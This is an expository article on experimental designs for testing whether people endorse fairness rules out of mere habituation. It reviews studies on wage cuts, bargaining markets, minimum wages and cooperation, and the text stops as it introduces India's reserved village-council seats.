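# Testing whether people endorse a fairness rule only because they are used to it: randomized exposure and withdrawal designs

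## What habituated endorsement is and why a survey cannot detect it

An allocation rule is a stated or enforced way of dividing a good or a burden among people. For example, a company may split a bonus equally, or a school may fill its places by exam score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* lists several bases for such rules, including equality, individual characteristics and free transactions. People disagree about which basis is right, but those who have lived under a rule for some time often come to call it fair. Researchers in economics, psychology and political science have tried to find out how much of this approval is just habit.

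Endorsing a rule means judging it fair. Researchers measure endorsement by what people say, or by choices that require them to give something up. A worker who turns down a job because the pay seems unfair gives up money, so some experimenters record the reservation wage, the lowest wage a worker will accept. Others remove self-interest by questioning spectators, participants who judge or divide other people's payoffs and have no stake in the result.

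Endorsement of a rule is habituated when it exists because the person has lived under that rule, and they would have endorsed a different rule if they had lived under that one instead. It is reflective when the person holds it for reasons and keeps it after considering the case against the rule. An endorsement can be both, since a person may come to a rule through habit, examine it later and keep it. Philosophers discuss whether such an origin should count against the endorsement under the name of adaptive preferences. An endorsement can also be neither, as when someone learned as a child that equal shares are fair, would say so whatever rule they lived under, and has never heard an objection.

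Real opinions probably mix habit and reflection. *Raising the Question on 'Who Should Get What?' Again* compares two influences on people's ideas of fair earnings: "ideal standards", meaning the distribution rule a person prefers, and "existential standards", meaning existing conditions, such as average pay, that people use as reference points. Both mattered. The two standards do not correspond exactly to reflection and habit, since a person's ideal standard may itself come from what they grew up with.

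### Two kinds of work team

Suppose a company packs parcels in small teams and pays each team a monthly bonus. Half of the teams split the bonus equally, and the other half divide it in proportion to the number of parcels each member packed. After six months, the company surveys everyone, and in each group 80 percent of members call their own team's rule fair. This pattern is fairly common, and it has at least four possible explanations.

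People may have got used to the rule. In the first month, the fast packers in an equal-share team complained about splitting the bonus equally with the slow ones. By the sixth month, the team took the equal split for granted and rarely thought about alternatives. If the same people had been in a proportional-share team, they would have come to accept proportional shares in the same way.

Team members may also have come to endorse their rule because they learned that it works. Those on equal-share teams may have noticed that colleagues helped each other and nobody hoarded the easy parcels, while those on proportional teams may have noticed that everyone packed faster. Changing one's mind on such evidence is not habituation in any worrying sense. But it is hard to tell apart from habituation, because both lead people to approve of the rule they have. Someone who learned the merits of equal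 shares by living with them might have learned the merits of proportional shares by living with those instead.

In the third story, nobody changes their mind. Of the hundred people who joined the equal-share teams, 60 approved of the rule from the first day and 40 did not. Twenty-five of the 40 quit. The survey covers only the 75 who stayed, and 60 of them, or 80 percent, approve of the rule.

In the fourth explanation, the causal order is reversed, and teams adopted their rule because members already approved of it. Each team voted on its first day, and the winning rule received an average of 80% of the votes.

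### What the survey leaves open

A survey of people under one rule yields one number, and all four explanations predict it. Habituation is a claim about what the same people would have said under the other rule, and nobody in the survey has lived under that rule. Asking more questions helps only a little. The company could ask members whether they would feel differently in the other kind of team, but they would be guessing. It could also check whether long-serving members approve more than recent ones, as habituation predicts, but the same pattern would appear if objectors tended to leave, because fewer of them would remain among the long-serving members.

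Surveying the same people on their first day and again after six months is better. The first survey shows who already favored the rule, which deals with the fourth story, and tracing the people who quit can deal with the third. But this design still cannot separate habituation from learning, or from anything else that happened in the meantime, such as a good year for bonuses that made everyone feel generous.

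Comparing the two kinds of team does not fix the survey either if people had some say in which kind they joined. The same problem arises in comparisons across countries. In *The Status Quo and Perceptions of Fairness*, the political scientist Kris-Stella Trump (2013) reviewed cross-national surveys that repeatedly found a strong correlation between perceiving larger income gaps and regarding larger gaps as fair. But Trump points out that the surveys could not establish the direction of causation. Large gaps may make people tolerant of them, but tolerant people may also vote for policies that widen the gaps.

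Random assignment removes this circularity. If the company draws lots to decide which rule each team gets, the two groups start out with the same mix of opinions on average, because the draw doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. (Chance could still produce lopsided groups with six teams, but this is much less likely with sixty.) This rules out the fourth story, since nobody chose the rule. To rule out the third, researchers also have to question everyone the lottery placed, including those who have left, because people can still quit after the draw. In the invented company, this means asking all one hundred people who joined the equal-share teams, and measured approval falls from 80 percent to 60 percent.

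If the groups still disagree about what is fair, their different experience of the rules is the likely cause. The disagreement could also come from a demand effect, a change in answers that occurs when people guess what the researcher hopes to find. Drawing lots also does not separate habit from learning, because living under a rule produces both.

Trump tested the country-level question in a small experiment of this kind. Participants competed in an anagram contest against a rival who was secretly working with the researcher and always scored two points more. The prizes for winner and loser were randomly set at either $9 and $1 or $6 and $4. After losing, participants said how they would divide the $10 if they designed the game. Those assigned the more unequal prizes recommended a more unequal division. This suggests that exposure influences what people recommend, a direction of causation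 that the surveys could not establish. However, the exposure lasted only a few minutes, compared with six months of bonuses, and the analysis included only 53 people.

### Where the idea comes from

The modern version of the suspicion goes back to Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. They telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked whether various actions by firms were fair. In one scenario, a photocopying shop's only employee earns $9 an hour. A nearby factory closes, unemployment rises, and other shops now hire reliable workers at $7. When the owner cut the employee's wage to $7, 83 percent of respondents called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner paid a replacement $7, only 27 percent of a separate sample did. The job, the new wage and the local labor market are the same in both versions, but only the first worker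 had already been earning $9.

Kahneman and colleagues explained the contrast with the "reference transaction", a relevant precedent that sets the terms to which people feel entitled. The precedent is usually the current wage for an employee and the current rent for a tenant. A new hire has no such claim to the previous worker's wage. Existing employees also seem to lose their claim when their employer changes trade. When a house painter went into landscaping, where wages were lower, and cut his two assistants' pay from $9 to $7, 63 percent of respondents found the cut acceptable.

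Kahneman and colleagues wrote that a reference transaction serves as a basis for fairness judgments "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just". They added that terms people at first see as unfair may in time become the reference. In the packing teams, an equal split that outraged half the members in January could by June be the standard against which they judge every other split.

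The evidence that people judge a wage cut against the current wage was quite good, but the evidence that they come to accept terms they once thought unfair was much weaker. The surveys varied the stories that respondents heard but changed nothing in the respondents' own lives. The paper relied for adaptation on earlier psychological studies, which suggested that any stable state of affairs tends to become accepted, at least in the sense that alternatives stop coming readily to mind. This is a weak sense of "accepted", because a packer who never thinks of proportional shares has not yet judged equal shares to be fairer.

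The paper's other evidence was that people's judgments of what fairness requires were close to their predictions of what firms would do. In one scenario, a gardener learned that he could hire equally good workers for less. When his business was doing poorly, 67 percent of respondents said it would be fair to replace his workers or bargain their pay down, and 75 percent predicted that he would try to cut his labor costs. When business was good, the figures were further apart, at 25 and 49 percent. Even a perfect match would have been ambiguous, because firms may behave as people think they should. Kahneman and colleagues called their approach purely descriptive and confined the analysis to cases in which nobody disputes the fairness of the reference transaction, but a test of habituation has to begin with cases in which people do dispute it.

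Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, started from the 1986 passage and varied people's experience directly. Some participants received offers in a market where two proposers competed for one responder, which drove offers up. Others were in a market where two responders competed for one proposer's offer, which drove offers down. All of them then played the same one-to-one game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and the responder either accepts or leaves both players with nothing. At the start of this game, the lowest offer responders would accept was on average 36 percent higher among those who came from the market with higher offers. A survey of traders in a single market could not have shown this difference. The experiment changed the offers people were used to, not a declared rule for dividing things, so it bears only indirectly on the packing teams.

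The mere exposure effect may explain more simply how familiarity leads people to endorse a rule. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) proposed the general hypothesis that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it, where "mere" exposure means only that the person can perceive the thing. The experimental evidence included nonsense words and symbols, which are very different from bonuses. Zajonc also warned that studies of real contact between people cannot isolate the effect of exposure, because contact also involves cooperation, reward and much else, as does spending six months in a team.

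Repetition does seem to affect moral judgment, though. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, found across seven experiments that people judge a transgression less severely after repeatedly encountering an identical description of it. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* reports a similar effect outside the laboratory. The researchers texted headlines about corporate wrongdoing to 607 American adults, who after 15 days rated those wrongdoings as less unethical than new ones. But judging a wrong less harshly is different from calling it fair, and the participants were reading about misdeeds rather than living under a rule.

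### Three tests

The tracking test measures whether people tend to endorse whichever rule they happened to get. The tracking effect, T, is the share endorsing rule A among people assigned to A, minus the share endorsing A among people assigned to B. Researchers therefore have to ask everyone about the same rule, whereas the company in the example asked each team only about its own. Suppose the company now assigns the rules by lot and, after six months, 70 percent of the people under equal shares endorse equal shares, compared with 30 percent of those under proportional shares. T is then 40 percentage points. People who would endorse equal shares under either rule raise both percentages equally, and people who would never endorse them raise neither, so both groups drop out of the subtraction. T is therefore the share of people whose view follows their rule, minus the presumably small share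 who turn against whichever rule they live under.

Withdrawal means ending a rule that people have lived under, whether or not another rule replaces it. The test shows whether the disagreement between the groups outlasts the rules that produced it. It measures this with the persistence share, P, which is the tracking effect after withdrawal divided by the tracking effect at the end of exposure. If the company abolishes the bonus and the gap between the two groups shrinks from 40 points to 16, P is 0.4.

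In the counterargument test, researchers ask people for their reasons, give every group the same arguments for and against each rule, and measure endorsement again to see whether the groups still disagree. The gap share after arguments, C, is the tracking effect after the test divided by the tracking effect before it. If the gap falls from 40 points to 30, C is 0.75. P and C are both fractions of a tracking effect, so they are meaningful only if that effect was clearly above zero initially.

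## Assigning different rules to comparable groups

To measure a tracking effect, researchers put comparable people under different rules and then give them all the same fairness task. In the parcel company, this exposure stage would begin before anyone knew which rule they would get. The company would describe four packers in another city, list how many parcels each packed, and ask every worker to divide a bonus among them. Anyone who gave all four the same amount would count as endorsing equal shares. The workers would answer as spectators, so fast and slow packers would have no selfish reason to answer differently.

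This baseline measurement records people's opinions before the rules can affect them. It also shows whether the groups differed by chance from the start, for example if one already favored equal shares more than the others. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would hide some of the effect. Asking several weeks before the draw makes this less likely.

The company then draws lots to give a third of the teams equal shares (rule A), a third shares in proportion to output (rule B), and the remaining teams no bonus, and so no rule for dividing one. These arrangements last six months, during which the two rules must result in noticeably different payments. If all the members of a team pack about the same number of parcels, equal and proportional shares are nearly the same, and the workers have no distinctive rule to get used to. The company should therefore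 check the pay records before it looks at anyone's opinions.

After six months, every worker divides a bonus among four strangers. This task should not reuse the wording or amounts of either bonus scheme, or workers may repeat a figure they have seen on their payslips.

### Calculating the tracking effect

In symbols, the tracking effect is

T = E_A − E_B

where E_A and E_B are the shares endorsing rule A in the groups assigned to A and to B. Suppose the company gets the following results, which are invented:

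| Group | Endorse equal shares at baseline | Endorse equal shares after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (A) | 52% | 70% |
| Proportional shares (B) | 48% | 30% |
| No bonus | 50% | 60% |

T is 40 percentage points, as before, but the equal-share group was already 4 points ahead at baseline by chance. If the company compares changes instead of final levels, the effect is (70 − 52) − (30 − 48) = 36 points. With many teams, the two calculations should give similar results, and the second is usually more precise because it removes some of the chance differences between the groups. Some workers will divide the money in neither way, so the company can also calculate a separate tracking effect for proportional shares, which may differ in size.

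The group with no rule makes it possible to separate the effects of the two rules. Support for equal shares rose by 18 points among workers under equal shares and fell by 18 among those under proportional shares. It also rose by 10 points among workers who had no bonus at all, perhaps because of a public argument about executive pay. Compared with that group, living under equal shares added only 8 points, while living under proportional shares took away 28. Most of the tracking effect therefore came from people getting used to proportional shares. A company that wanted to know whether approval of its equal-share scheme was mere habit would draw quite different conclusions from 8 points than from 18.

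A group with no rule is hard to construct, however. Workers without a bonus still receive wages, which follow some rule, and they may resent missing out on the money. Giving them all the same fixed bonus would remove the resentment, but it would introduce a rule of equal shares.

In *History Dependence and the Formation of Social Preferences*, Cooper and Stockman (2011) had participants play a three-person game in which players decided in turn whether to contribute to a shared benefit, which the group received only if enough of them contributed. They gave different groups very different experiences in the first half, and also ran control sessions without this manipulation. Choices in the control sessions changed as people gained experience, and every treatment moved choices toward those of the experienced control players. In the long run, play was indistinguishable across treatments. Cooper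 and Stockman concluded that their participants were mostly discovering their preferences, not constructing them out of early experience. The study measured contributions, so it doesn't directly concern what people call fair, but it does show that assigned experience can fail to leave a lasting difference. The control sessions also show that people's choices can shift a good deal for reasons unrelated to the assignment.

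### Bargaining after a good or a bad market

Herz and Taubinsky ran three experiments with a total of 444 participants, using different markets in place of the parcel company's different rules. In the main experiment, 150 people, mostly students in Zurich, divided 100 chips in each round. A chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal division of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. In the first 15 rounds, offers averaged 78 chips in the favorable market, where proposers competed, and 31 in the unfavorable market. Participants did not know that the other market existed.

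Everyone then played 15 rounds of the one-to-one game with changing partners. Before seeing each offer, responders entered the smallest number of chips they would accept, and the computer enforced it. In the first round, responders from the unfavorable market set an average minimum of 36 chips, and those from the favorable market set 49. This 13-chip difference is the 36 percent gap. It corresponds to T, although it is a difference in average amounts rather than in percentages of people.

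Herz and Taubinsky report that the gap shrank by about half over the 15 rounds. This fits their estimated trend of 0.44 chips per round, although elsewhere in the paper they describe a smaller decline, to about 10 chips. Some narrowing was to be expected, since both groups were now playing the same game and their recent experiences were becoming more alike. The evidence is also weaker than the headline figure suggests, because the first-round comparison rests on 75 responders and the average difference over all 15 rounds was significant only at the 10 percent level.

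The experiment had no baseline measurement, but random assignment makes up for that on average. It also had no group that skipped the markets, so we can't tell whether the favorable market raised people's standards, the unfavorable one lowered them, or both.

A further ambiguity concerns what changed in people's minds. Herz and Taubinsky describe a responder with two quantities. The first, r, is the share of the total money that the responder feels entitled to. The second, β, is how much the responder minds getting less than that. With their payoffs, the smallest acceptable offer is

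300βr / (2βr + β + 1)

which rises with both r and β. Suppose everyone minds unfairness equally, with β at 0.67. The formula then yields roughly 36 and 49 chips if people from the unfavorable market feel entitled to 39 percent of the money and people from the favorable market to 61 percent. But it yields the same two numbers if everyone feels entitled to exactly half and β is 0.46 in one group and 0.94 in the other. In the first case the markets changed people's views of what is fair. In the second, everyone still agreed about fairness, and those from the unfavorable market had merely become more willing to put up with unfairness. Only the first is a change in endorsement, and the choices in the experiment fit both equally well.

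Nobody asked the responders whether an offer was fair. Rejecting an offer meant giving up money, so their decisions had real stakes. But people can reject an offer because it disappoints them rather than because they think it unfair, and Herz and Taubinsky accept that naive expectations carried over from the market could explain part of the result.

### Seeing low offers and receiving them

A responder in the favorable market both sees high offers and earns a lot, so the main experiment cannot separate the two influences. Herz and Taubinsky ran two more experiments to separate them.

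In the Role Switch experiment, with 120 participants, proposers became responders after the markets closed. Proposers who had competed with each other had seen generous offers but earned 19 percent of their group's money on average, while proposers in the other market had seen low offers but earned 70 percent. Seeing higher offers therefore went with earning less. In the Full Information experiment, with 174 participants, everyone learned the average offer in both markets after each round. Responders in the two markets had the same information about offers, but those in the favorable market earned 66 percent of their group's money and those in the unfavorable market earned 7 percent.

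Across the three experiments, seeing offers that were 10 percentage points higher raised the smallest offer people would accept in the first round by about 2.6 chips, and earning a share 10 points higher raised it by about 1.3. Herz and Taubinsky attribute 50 to 75 percent of the effect to observing outcomes and the rest to people's own payoffs. This suggests that people could get used to a way of dividing things largely by watching it happen to others.

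Herz and Taubinsky reject a simple version of the explanation that responders were anchored by numbers from the earlier task. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a figure one has in mind and adjust too little, so someone who has just seen fifteen offers of around 78 chips might enter a high number without any thought of fairness. They give three reasons. First, an anchor is a number a person has seen, so it cannot explain why people's own earnings also mattered. Second, responders in the markets only accepted or refused offers, so they had no habit of entering a number. Third, participants in the Full Information experiment saw the other market's offers while their own market was still running. If such numbers worked as anchors, proposers should have offered less in the high-offer market and more in the low-offer market than in the other experiments, but they behaved just as before. I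 find the third reason the most convincing for numbers in general, but it depends on competition having left proposers free enough for an anchor to affect their offers.

### Cooperation carried over into giving

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, varied how well cooperation paid and then measured generosity. Participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the cooperative treatment, each game continued after every round with probability 7/8, so partners usually met again and could reward or punish each other. In the uncooperative treatment, the probability was only 1/8, and exploiting a cooperative partner paid slightly more. Participants learned to cooperate in the first treatment and to defect in the second.

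Everyone then made the same one-off decisions with real money, including a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a passive recipient. Participants from the cooperative treatment gave away 22.7 percent on average, compared with 9.5 percent for those from the uncooperative treatment. Because cooperation earns more, Peysakhovich and Rand gave the uncooperative group a larger starting sum. By the time of the dictator game, the cooperative group had slightly less money than the uncooperative group, so wealth cannot explain its greater generosity.

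The recipients in this laboratory experiment had also played the first stage, so participants may have been judging them by the partners they had just met. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans and told them prominently that the recipient had not played the earlier games. The averages were 27.4 and 16.5 percent.

A person can think an equal split is fair and still keep the money, so generosity is not the same as endorsement. A second laboratory experiment, with 122 participants, came closer to measuring endorsement. After the same kind of exposure, participants could pay to punish strangers who had behaved selfishly toward someone else, and they also rated how socially inappropriate each action was. Those from the cooperative treatment punished the most selfish actions significantly more. Their ratings differed in the same direction, but not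 significantly. The ratings were the measure closest to a stated fairness judgment, and they gave the weakest result. Peysakhovich and Rand suggest that ratings may be less sensitive than costly choices, but the exposure may instead have changed what people did more than what they thought.

Some evidence suggests that habit contributed to the results. In the first laboratory experiment, participants also answered three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The treatments had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, and no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. Peysakhovich and Rand take this to mean that the exposure changed people's intuitive responses, which more reflective people override. But the comparison is between different kinds of people, so it does not show that any one person would have dropped the habit after thinking about it.

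This study also lacked a neutral group, so the cooperative games may have made people more generous, or the uncooperative games may have made them less so. Peysakhovich and Rand expect Americans who have played neither kind of game to resemble the cooperative group, because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. If so, most of the difference between the groups came from people learning to be selfish in the uncooperative games.

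### Learning another person's sense of fairness

*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) is the study that measured fairness judgments most directly. It concerns offers that unfairly favor the person receiving them, which people seldom refuse. In the first of two online experiments, 200 Americans responded to offers ranging from 10 to 90 percent of a sum and rated the fairness of most of these offers from 1 to 7. They then accepted or refused 100 offers on behalf of another person, the "Teacher", and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they responded to offers for themselves again.

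The experimenters scripted the Teacher's preferences. One Teacher refused only offers that gave the Teacher too little, while the other also refused offers that gave the Teacher too much. Zhang and colleagues had a baseline, so they could compare changes, as in the second calculation for the parcel company. People with the second Teacher increased their refusals of a 90 percent share by 15 percentage points more than the other group did, and their fairness ratings of such offers fell by about one point relative to that group. For a 70 percent share, the differences were 10 percentage points and 0.86 rating points.

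In the second experiment, participants received no feedback about the most extreme offers, but those with the second Teacher still became 12 percentage points more likely than the others to refuse a 90 percent share. They had apparently learned something more general than how to respond to particular offers. This matters for the study of rules because endorsing a rule means applying it to new cases.

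Here, too, it is unclear which group changed. According to an earlier version of the paper, published in January 2025, refusals of the 90 percent share in the second experiment rose by 6 points among people whose Teacher refused such offers and fell by 6 points among those whose Teacher accepted them. Only the fall was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Half of the 12-point gap therefore came from the group meant to serve as the comparison. In the final version, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this group may have been learning to accept generous offers, and recommend adding a group with no feedback or with an indifferent Teacher. In its assessment of the earlier version, the journal called the evidence "incomplete" and criticized the statistics, the modeling and the strength of the claims.

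Participants rated fairness, so this study measured endorsement in the ordinary sense, but it did not have them live under a rule. They repeatedly learned another person's opinions, including that person's fairness ratings, and then gave ratings on the same scale. This is closer to instruction than to getting used to a bonus scheme, and it gave participants a strong hint about which answers the researchers wanted.

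### Where the exposure stage breaks down

No one in these experiments announced a rule for dividing money and then applied it. The offers in Zurich came from competition, and participants could see them as the going rate without thinking anyone had declared them right. An announced rule also signals what the person announcing it considers appropriate. Herz and Taubinsky draw this contrast with a minimum-wage experiment by Falk, Fehr and Zehnder, whose participants may have inferred from the wage floor what pay was appropriate. People might therefore endorse an announced rule more readily than a market outcome, or they might resent it as an imposition, and the 13-chip gap gives little guidance on which to expect.

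The exposures were also short. Peysakhovich and Rand produced their effect in less than 20 minutes, and sessions of the main Zurich experiment averaged 75 minutes, including both phases and the instructions. Six months of bonuses could have a much larger effect, because people would have time to forget the alternatives, or a smaller one, if the laboratory results depend on the experience being fresh. Peysakhovich and Rand did not vary the length of exposure, and they say their treatment does not erase a lifetime of earlier experience. A researcher could test the effect of duration by assigning some teams to one month under a rule and others to six.

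The longer a study runs, the more likely workers are to learn how other teams are paid, since packers from different teams eat lunch together and talk. If observing outcomes matters as much as the Zurich experiments suggest, these workers will partly get used to the other rule too, and T will understate the effect of living under one rule alone. Hearing about the other rule can also widen the gap. A fast packer on an equal-share team who learns what fast packers earn elsewhere may turn against equal shares out of envy, while a slow packer on the same team may become grateful for them. The company could ask workers at the end what they knew about the other teams. It could also assign whole warehouses to a rule instead of individual teams, which would limit the talk between groups but leave fewer independent groups to compare.

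## Withdrawing a rule and measuring what remains

Once the parcel company has measured its tracking effect of 40 points, it can end both rules and, some time later, ask everyone to divide a bonus among strangers again. If the workers were only going along with whatever rule was in force, the gap between the groups should close. In symbols, the persistence share is

P = T_after / T_end

where T_end and T_after are the tracking effects at the end of exposure and after withdrawal. P is 1 if the gap has not changed and 0 if it has closed. It is negative if the groups have changed places, so that the former equal-share workers now support equal shares less than the others do.

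The company should question the same people both times, including those who have left, to see how individual views changed. If the gap falls from 40 points to 16, some workers may have kept their view while the rest dropped it, or many may have switched in both directions, with most of the switches cancelling out.

### How to end a rule

The simplest way to withdraw the rule is to abolish the bonus in every team without replacing it. Both groups then work under the same conditions, so any difference that remains comes from their past. If 58 percent of the former equal-share workers and 42 percent of the others endorse equal shares two months later, the gap is 16 points. But workers also lose money when the bonus ends, and they may keep endorsing the old rule because they miss the payments.

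Alternatively, the company could move everyone to proportional shares. Nothing changes for the half of the workers who already had them, while the former equal-share workers lose one rule and start getting used to another. If the gap shrinks, the former equal-share workers may have lost the old habit or acquired a new one. This is a good way to test whether opposition to a new rule will fade, but P no longer isolates what remains of the old rule's effect. A replacement that neither group has lived under, such as shares by length of service, would avoid favoring either side. Herz and Taubinsky's move from two markets to a single bargaining game resembled this, and the gap there shrank over time.

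The company could also swap the rules partway through, so that half of the teams go from equal to proportional shares and the other half go from proportional to equal. If workers approve of whatever rule is in force, support for equal shares will be 30 percent in the group that had them first and 70 percent in the group that has them now, so T_after is −40 points and P is −1. A P of 0 is harder to interpret here. The old rule may have left no trace and the new one may have had no effect yet, or each may account for 20 points in opposite directions. The company could distinguish these cases by abolishing the bonus in some teams while it swaps the rules in others. Swapping also gives everyone both rules for the same length of time, which may make the study easier for workers to accept.

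However the company withdraws the rule, it has to announce the change, and workers may take the announcement as a judgment on the rule. If managers explain that equal shares "did not work out", support for equal shares will probably fall for that reason alone. The company can reduce this problem by telling everyone at the start that the bonus scheme will change after six months.

### A minimum wage introduced and removed

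Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, reversed the order of the periods with and without a rule. They ran ten sessions with 240 students in Zurich, with six firms and eighteen workers in each session. In every period, the computer matched each firm with three workers, and the firm offered a single wage to as many of them as it liked. Before seeing the offer, each worker stated a reservation wage and earned nothing that period if it was above the offer. Three employed workers together brought in 1,000 points, so an equal split between them and the firm gave each of the four 250.

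Each session had 15 periods with a minimum wage of 220 points and 15 without one. Five sessions began without the minimum wage and five began with it. Before its introduction, firms paid 188 on average, and only 8 percent of wages were above 220. Under the minimum wage, the average was 237.7, and in the sessions that introduced it, 93 percent of wages were above 220. Firms had good reason to pay more than the minimum, because 49 percent of reservation wages in those sessions were now above 220. In the sessions that began with the minimum wage, removing it lowered the average wage to 213, still well above 188. The mean reservation wage was 145 before introduction and 157 after removal, while the median was 150 before and 200 after.

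Falk and colleagues did not expect this result from existing theories of fairness. Some of these theories hold that people judge an offer partly by what else the other side could have offered. An offer of 220 looks generous from a firm that could have offered 50, but not from one that the law forces to pay 220. This would explain why workers demanded more under the minimum wage, but it also implies that their demands should have fallen back fully once firms were free to pay less. They did not, so Falk and colleagues speculate that workers had become used to high wages and felt entitled to them.

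The regressions in the paper supply both parts of P:

| Measure | Increase under the minimum wage | Increase remaining after removal | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | 50.11 | 25.70 | 0.51 |
| Median reservation wage | 64.01 | 26.67 | 0.42 |
| Mean reservation wage | 78.31 | 11.70 (not significant) | 0.15 |

### Why the three figures differ

The mean and the median differ because reservation wages were more spread out after removal than before introduction. The share at 200 or more was 52 percent after removal, compared with 28 percent before introduction, but the share below 30 was also higher, at 17 percent compared with 10. These very low wages pull down the mean and barely affect the median. The estimate for the mean is also imprecise, with a standard error of 9.57 points, so the data are compatible with a P of zero and with one of about 0.4.

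Even the median depends on how it is calculated. The regression uses the median of each session in each period. The median of all the reservation wages pooled together is 150 before introduction and 200 after removal. Under the minimum wage it was at most 220, since only 49 percent of reservation wages were higher than that. The pooled median therefore rose by at most 70 points, and 50 of those points remained after removal, so P is at least 0.71. Because the same workers' choices can give a P as low as 0.15 or as high as at least 0.71, a researcher should decide which summary to use before seeing the results.

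The reservation wages recorded under the minimum wage may also overstate workers' standards. A worker who would accept any permitted offer could enter 220 or any lower number with the same result. If many such workers entered 220, the 78-point increase exaggerates how much their standards had risen, and P is too low.

Wages gave the highest P of the three, but they depend on firms as well as workers. Falk and colleagues calculated the most profitable wage for firms, given workers' reservation wages in each session. That wage averaged 177 before introduction and 184 after removal, a difference of 7 points (20 using medians), while the wages firms actually paid differed by almost 26. Workers' demands may therefore explain only part of the difference. Firms that had paid around 238 for 15 periods may also have been reluctant to try much lower offers.

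This is also why a wage does not by itself show that anyone endorses the minimum wage. An employer who thinks the minimum wage was absurd may keep paying 213 because he would lose workers if he cut it. The reservation wage is closer to what workers think, but it only shows what pay they will accept. A worker could hold out for 200 and still oppose minimum wages. Like the responders in Herz and Taubinsky's experiment, a worker could also refuse a lower wage out of disappointment, without thinking it unfair.

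The comparison also mixes the effect of the minimum wage with the effect of experience. The figures before introduction come from the first 15 periods of one set of sessions, and the figures after removal come from the last 15 periods of another. If workers become more demanding with experience, part of the remaining gap is unrelated to the minimum wage. If they become less demanding, the true P is higher than the calculated one. This is a serious possibility, because people's choices in Cooper and Stockman's control sessions changed considerably with experience alone. Researchers could settle the question by adding sessions with no minimum wage in either half, then comparing workers in periods 16 to 30 who had worked under a minimum wage with workers in the same periods who never had.

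### A figure that nobody had to follow

Workers may have taken the minimum wage of 220 points as a hint about what pay was appropriate. To test this, Falk and colleagues ran two more sessions, each with 15 periods without a rule, then 15 with a guideline of 220 points. They told everyone that the guideline was not binding. The mean reservation wage still rose from 115 to 154, and the average wage rose from 175 to 206. However, almost no worker asked for more than 220, whereas nearly half of the reservation wages under the binding minimum were above 220.

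The 39-point increase is half as large as the one under the binding minimum wage. The comparison is rough, because there were only two sessions and these workers started out 30 points lower than those in the main experiment. But it suggests that people can raise their demands after merely hearing a number, before they have had time to get used to anything. This makes P harder to interpret, because ending a legal obligation does not erase the information people took from it. A worker who believed that the experimenters considered 220 a decent wage could still believe it after the removal, and in the data this would look the same as a sense of entitlement. Falk and colleagues never withdrew the guideline. If they had, and reservation wages had stayed up, the persistence after the binding minimum wage was removed would have been weaker evidence that people had got used to high pay.

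### Consumers and a minimum wage

Danz, Engelmann and Kübler (2020), in *Do Legal Standards Affect Ethical Concerns of Consumers?*, found no such persistence in wages. Their experiment in Berlin had 640 participants, divided into markets of one consumer, two firms and two workers. Each firm set a price and a wage per unit. The consumer saw both firms' prices and wages and bought up to ten units, each worth 25 points to the consumer. The workers made no decisions and only received their wages. All five would earn the same if both firms charged 20, paid a wage of 10 and sold five units each.

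Each market ran for 40 periods, with a minimum wage of either 3 or 6 in force for either the first 20 periods or the last 20. This gave four versions, with 32 markets in each. Participants knew from the beginning that a rule would change halfway, but not which one, so they had less reason to interpret the removal as a judgment on the minimum wage.

| Minimum wage | Average wage offer before any minimum wage | With the minimum wage in place from the start | After its removal |
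|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.51 | 4.92 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 6.69 | 3.20 |

P is −0.13 for the lower minimum wage and −0.18 for the higher one, so wages ended up slightly below where they would have started without the rule. These averages leave out the first six periods of each half, whereas Falk and colleagues counted all 15 periods. Wages were still falling in the first periods after the removal, so the averages may miss a brief aftereffect.

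The two experiments also differ in whether workers could influence wages. Zurich workers could refuse a low wage, and firms had to take this into account. Berlin workers had to accept whatever they were given, so what they had come to expect could not affect the outcome. The Zurich minimum was also close to an equal division (220 out of 250), while the Berlin minimums were well below one (3 or 6 out of 10). Workers may feel more entitled to a wage that already seemed roughly fair.

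Danz and colleagues focused mainly on consumers, counting a purchase as non-selfish if the consumer bought at least one unit from the more expensive firm. After adjusting for the prices and wages on offer, they found that introducing a minimum wage of 3 reduced the probability of such purchases by 11 percentage points, and introducing a minimum of 6 reduced it by 25 points. Removing these minimums raised the probability by 11 and 24 points, respectively. Consumers apparently relied on the law to ensure fairness and took more responsibility themselves once it was removed.

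The study measured behavior, not opinions about the minimum wage, and the two could easily move in opposite directions. A consumer who strongly approves of a minimum wage may stop paying extra for fairness because the rule already protects the workers. A researcher who treated non-selfish purchases as a sign of endorsement would then conclude that approval had fallen.

The experiment also shows that P can be meaningless when the tracking effect is small. Danz and colleagues estimated the weight consumers gave to fairness relative to their own earnings. In markets that began with a minimum wage of 6, the weight was 0.22, and it rose to 0.38 after the minimum was removed. In markets that had no minimum wage yet but would later get a minimum of 6, it was 0.27. The gap was therefore −0.05 under the rule and 0.11 after removal, which makes P about −2. However, the weight was 0.40 in markets that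 would later get a minimum of 3, although participants in both sets of markets without a minimum had faced exactly the same conditions up to that point. Since two groups under identical conditions differed by more than 0.1, a gap of 0.05 is too small to use as the denominator of P.

### Reserved council seats in India

Laboratory exposures last an hour or two, but some real rules have applied for years and then lapsed in places chosen at random. India reserves a share of local political offices for women, and the reserved places change from one election to the next. In West Bengal, only women can become chief of a village council when the post is reserved. Men can compete again when the reservation moves elsewhere.

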